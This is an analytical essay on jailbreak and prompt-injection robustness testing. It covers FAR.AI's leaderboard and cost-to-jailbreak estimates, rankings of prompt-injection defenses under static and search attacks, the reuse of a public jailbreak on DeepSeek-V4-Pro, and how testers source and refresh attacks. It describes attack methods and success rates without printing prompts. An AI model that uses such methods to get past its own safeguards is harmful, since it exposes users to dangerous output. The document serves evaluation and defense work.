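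Timm and colleagues argue that these errors don't affect the order of the models, because the judge missed similar shares of the jailbreaks on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 (25% and 23%). They couldn't measure the miss rate on Claude or GPT models, because human reviewers found no real jailbreaks in 100 answers from each of two earlier versions. By the rule of three, that result puts an upper limit of about 3% on the share of jailbreaks among similar answers from each version.

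The July results no longer describe every company's newest model. In November, Gray Swan published results from its own tests of Google's Gemini 4 Neon and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The OpenAI model did better on the chemical test discussed earlier and on the biological test, where single attempts succeeded 2.9% of the time against the OpenAI model and 6.2% of the time against the Google model. FAR.AI ranked the two companies' earlier models in the same order. Neither model had a rate of zero, but Gray Swan counts single successes rather than universal jailbreaks.

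### What the dollar figures mean

The $58 and $278 are what FAR.AI spent on each model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which implies that the random search cost about $3,700 in total on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. The $58 figure covers jailbreaks that are universal in at least one domain. Most of those from random search worked in only one domain, and none was universal in biology. The technical results therefore don't support the claim in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that $58 is enough to develop an attack that works across every domain.

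An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also modeled the effort needed to find the first. In their model, the attacker picks combinations at random, tries each on eight requests, and drops those that succeed on fewer than half. The attacker then tests each survivor on up to 103 requests in total and stops when one passes. With a sample of 103, a jailbreak with a true success rate of 75% would pass a one-sided test about 5% of the time, and one with a rate of 85% would pass about 80% of the time.

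In simplified notation, the estimate is

$$\text{cost}=c\times\bigl[8+s\,(103-8)\bigr]\times\frac{1}{u}\times r,$$

where $c$ is the price of one attempt, $s$ the share of combinations that survive the first check, $u$ the share that pass both checks, and $r$ a correction for near-duplicates. Suppose an attempt costs two cents, 10% of combinations survive the first check and 2% pass both. Each combination then takes 17.5 attempts on average, and the attacker goes through 50 combinations, for a total of 875 attempts or $17.50. If $r$ is 2, the estimate doubles to $35.

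The correction $r$ raises the estimated cost of breaking a model if the jailbreaks that succeed against it are mostly variations on one idea. This is sensible for measuring how many different weaknesses the model has, but doubtful for predicting how much an attacker would spend, because an attacker who picks at random is as likely to hit one of ten near-copies as one of ten different jailbreaks.

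On this measure, a universal jailbreak for Grok costs between $102 and $206 in the four domains where FAR.AI found any, and one for Gemini between $307 and $581. Grok is cheaper to break by both methods, but the methods rank its domains differently. Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain by average spending, at $24, but the most expensive of the four in the cost model. The cost model discounts near-duplicates and jailbreaks that only just reach the threshold, so many of the cyber jailbreaks may have been one or the other. Changing the cost model's settings moved the dollar amounts a great deal but never changed the order of the AI models.

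### The $14,200 lower bound

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the share $u$ is zero, so the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues replace the zero with the largest share consistent with the data, using the rule of three. If none of 1,000 random combinations is universal, the share in the whole pool is probably below 0.3%, and an attacker would have to try at least 333 combinations on average. Timm and colleagues put the cost at more than $14,200, with 95% confidence.

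They report the same $14,200 for every model and domain without a universal jailbreak, whether the attacker makes the first check or skips it. By their formula, the cost should change with that choice and with the models' prices, which differ, so the figure works better as a common cap than as an estimate for a particular model. The headline claim of a more than hundredfold spread in cost compares this modeled cap with Grok's average of $58. If both numbers come from the cost model, Grok's median across domains is $164 and the ratio is about 87.

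The bound also applies only to an attacker who has FAR.AI's toolkit, picks combinations at random and learns nothing from failures. It is an average, so some attackers will find a universal jailbreak sooner. If exactly 0.3% of combinations were universal, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one among the first 100. A result of zero in 1,000 is also compatible with 300,000 universal jailbreaks in the pool, which is 0.3% of 100 million.

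An attacker without the toolkit would have to build something similar first, and the estimate leaves out that work. Timm and colleagues therefore present the dollar figures as a way to compare models rather than as real prices.

They also left out iterative attacks, which they call dynamic, because running a separate search against each model would have cost too much across so many combinations and requests. They acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stop making progress. The omission therefore matters most for the two models with a score of zero. The test does not rule out that an iterative attack, or a stronger static one, might break them for less than $14,200.

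### A standard that models can only fail

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the leaderboard. To meet it, a model must resist known and easily discovered versions of these jailbreaks in all five domains, using defenses that other companies already run in their products. Timm and colleagues say that a model can meet the standard and still be insecure, but that if it fails, its safeguards are certainly below the state of the art.

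*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls its test "a floor, not a clean bill of health", which is the right way to use a fixed attacker. A failure demonstrates a weakness, and the developer can't dismiss it as the work of an unrealistically capable opponent, because random combinations of mostly public techniques were enough to break the model. A pass shows only that this kind of attack failed.

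*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also suggests that governments could require the standard in public purchasing. This would give developers a stronger reason to fix failures that are easy to exploit, but also a reason to train on these particular techniques. The toolkit can generate as many examples as they want, and Timm and colleagues recommend using it to collect data for safeguards. A model trained that way might be safer, but a test drawn from the same toolkit would exaggerate the improvement, as testing with GCG did for R2D2.

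### Regressions between versions

A new version of a model can be safer on average and still have a weakness that the old one lacked. FAR.AI ran the same combinations on Grok 4.3 and its successor, Grok 4.5. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more, and random search found more on Grok 4.5 overall. Which model ranks as safer therefore depends on which domains and which combinations are counted.

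Cisco's *proprietary problems*, a study of 15 models, suggests that developers publish success rates for each family of attacks with every release. They could then hold back a release if it does worse on the attack procedures and types of content that matter most. Developers need this breakdown because two versions can have the same total and fail on different prompts. Suppose 40 of 1,000 stored prompts work on each version, but only ten work on both. Both versions have an ASR of 4%, but the new one fails on 30 prompts that the old one resisted.

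A fixed attacker detects regressions only in what it tests. In *Risk Under Pressure*, extra safety training made a Qwen3 model more resistant to PAIR but less resistant to a short run of GCG. A developer who tested each version with PAIR alone would have missed the drop in resistance to GCG.

### Whether a weak attacker ranks systems correctly

Some people who choose between models or defenses care only about how the options rank. If a weak attacker ranks the options correctly, these people may not need a strong one.

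How systems rank on jailbreak resistance can depend on the attack, because one system can resist garbled suffixes but be jailbroken by a persuasive story, while another can do the reverse. For example, RR and LAT looked about equally strong under automated attacks but not against Li and colleagues' human red-teamers. If resistance were a single quantity, almost any attack that sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed would rank systems correctly.

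FAR.AI's data look more favorable. Timm and colleagues compared the average success rates of the random and expert combinations for Grok and Gemini in each of the five domains, which gives ten pairs of numbers. The Spearman rank correlation between the random and expert rates was 0.93, on a scale where 1 means the two lists have the same order, 0 means the orders are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert made better use of the weak points that random search had already exposed and didn't find different ones.

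But the expert had little opportunity to find different ones, because both sets used the same 67 techniques and spread their attacks about evenly over the same 23 core strategies. The high correlation shows that combining these techniques more skillfully preserves the models' order, but it provides little evidence about attacks outside the toolkit. The correlation also leaves out Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it can't show which of those two is more robust.

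#### Seven defenses under a static attack and a search

Nasr and colleagues' prompt injection results allow a harder test, because AgentDojo's static template and the team's evolutionary search differ much more. The table ranks the seven defenses they tested on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1 for the lowest ASR. Tied defenses get the average of their ranks.

| Defense | Static attack | Rank | Search | Rank |
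|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0% | 1.5 | 71% | 1 |
| MELON | 0% | 1.5 | 89% | 2 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 3 | 90% | 3.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 4 | 95% | 6 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 5 | 94% | 5 |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 6.5 | 99% | 7 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 6.5 | 90% | 3.5 |

If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two ranks of defense $i$, and each set of ranks has an average of 4, Spearman's correlation is

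$$\rho=\frac{\sum_i (a_i-4)(b_i-4)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-4)^2\;\sum_i (b_i-4)^2}}=\frac{20.25}{\sqrt{27\times 27.5}}\approx 0.74.$$

The static attack therefore gives roughly the right order, even though its success rates are far too low. Two unrelated rankings of seven items would agree this well only about 3% of the time.

Most of the agreement comes from PIGuard and MELON, which stopped the static attack completely and also have the two lowest attack success rates under the search. For the other five defenses, the correlation is only 0.29. The static attack also can't distinguish PIGuard from MELON, although the search broke 71% of scenarios with PIGuard and 89% with MELON. Someone choosing a defense by the static results would see MELON as much better than Model Armor, but under the search MELON's rate differs from those of Model Armor and Protect AI by only about one scenario out of 80.

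The static attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, so all seven defenses tie. The search does rank them, but that ranking is nearly unrelated to the one on Gemini 2.5 Pro (correlation −0.14). Spotlighting, for example, came last on Gemini and first on GPT-5 Mini. Even a strong attacker's ranking of defenses may therefore hold only for the model used in the test.

A weak attacker ranks systems most reliably when the differences between them are large, such as the one between FAR.AI's two vulnerable models and the two that had no universal jailbreaks. For closer comparisons, testers can run a stronger attack on a sample of the systems and check whether the order changes. The sample should include some systems that scored zero, because the weak attacker cannot rank those against each other.

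### How public attacks lose value

Once an attack is public, developers can block its wording or train models to refuse it. Timm and colleagues expected copied prompts to work poorly for this reason, so they usually wrote new prompts based on the same ideas. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated commonly used robustness tests, leaving little room for improvement on them. OpenAI trained its own attacker model, also called GPT-Red, partly in response.

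The success rate on an old test can fall because the developer fixed the weakness behind the attack, which makes the model safer, or because the developer blocked one wording and a paraphrase would still work. Testers can tell which happened by running the original prompts alongside new versions of the same technique. If both fail, the fix is probably broad, but if only the originals fail, the old test no longer measures the weakness.

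Old attacks are still useful in some cases, however. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, for *Security Stress Test*. The model refused every harmful request they made directly. They then tried a jailbreak posted on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged on every request and took about 15 minutes of effort. Two other attacks, which took about 45 and 150 minutes to prepare, each succeeded 99.6% of the time.

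More effort did not raise the success rate, so the least demanding test was enough for this model. A developer could have found the problem before release by rerunning known jailbreaks for the previous version. Fixing it after release is much harder because the developer can't change copies that people have already downloaded. FAR.AI later used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of the harmful requests for its leaderboard.

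Uneven patching also affects rankings. A set of well-known jailbreaks partly measures which developers have kept up with public forums. That is reasonable for a minimum test, since attackers read the same forums, but using the set to rank general robustness favors developers who block known prompts one at a time.

### How testers choose, hide and renew attacks

Public attacks are easy for others to check but lose value as developers respond to them. Private attacks stay useful longer, but readers have to trust the tester. FAR.AI and two companies that publish rankings, Artificial Analysis and Gray Swan, handle this tradeoff differently.

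| Tester | Source of the attacks | What developers can see | How the test changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | Mostly public techniques in new combinations | The kinds of technique; leading developers also received an unredacted report | New combinations and revised versions of the standard |
| Artificial Analysis | Common adversarial techniques, alongside four public evaluations | The public evaluations | Harder techniques planned for later versions |
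| Gray Swan | Contests with prizes | The general subject; test items are private | New contests and new benchmark versions |

Artificial Analysis introduced its Safety Index in *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026). The index combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which tests whether models still refuse harmful requests under common adversarial techniques. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. Each model also receives harmless requests of the same type. The score combines the share of harmful requests the model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to refusals.

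FAR.AI's ranking uses only harmful requests, without harmless ones to balance them. Claude Fable 5's safeguards blocked all 360 of FAR.AI's plain requests before the model wrote anything. That may be ideal behavior, or the filters may be too broad. Testing harmless requests on the same subjects would show which.

The companies also differ in what they count as the system. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services, with whatever filters those include, but runs open models on its own machines without safety filters. The setups are unequal, but they reflect what an attacker can do, since someone who downloads a model can run it without filters. A low score for an open model doesn't show how well it would resist attacks in a product that adds filters.

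Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data. It gets new attacks from public contests, so its supply depends on whether skilled people keep taking part. It has run 19 contests since September 2024, paying out more than $1 million in prizes. According to Kahn, the version of its contest platform that opened in October 2026 offers another $300,000.

An attack that a person developed by trial and error becomes static once Gray Swan stores it and sends it to a new model. Contestants tailored it to the models in the contest, which may give later models an advantage. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, mostly on prompt injection, saved attacks worked much less often against other models than against the one they had first beaten. So a new model could score better than an older one partly because nobody has yet searched for the new model's particular weaknesses.

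Gray Swan also sells a service that avoids some of this problem. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises an attacker model that the company trained on strategies from its contests and adapts to each customer's policies. Such an attacker should find more weaknesses than stored prompts do, but its results are harder to compare across customers. Gray Swan therefore offers paid testing to the kinds of companies it ranks, and outsiders can't inspect the private items behind the ranking.

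Testers can keep their attacks private only to a limited extent. To test a closed model, they have to send the attacks to the developer's servers, where the developer may be able to identify and store them. FAR.AI went further and gave leading developers an unredacted report before publication so that they could fix the weaknesses. The next test of those companies' models will therefore need new combinations, and preferably new techniques.

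Collecting more attacks doesn't necessarily make a test cover anything new. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a large collection of successful prompt injections may consist mostly of one attack repeated, and that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. Testers should therefore count distinct techniques as well as prompts.

Replacing attacks also makes new results hard to compare with earlier ones. If attacks succeed 5% of the time against a model on last year's test and 8% of the time against its successor on this year's, the successor may be weaker or the new test may be harder. Testers can find out which by running the older model on the new test as well, or by keeping some of the old attacks in every edition and reporting them separately. Rerunning the older model is better when developers have had time to train on the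 old attacks, but if the model is closed, testers can do this only while the developer still offers that version.
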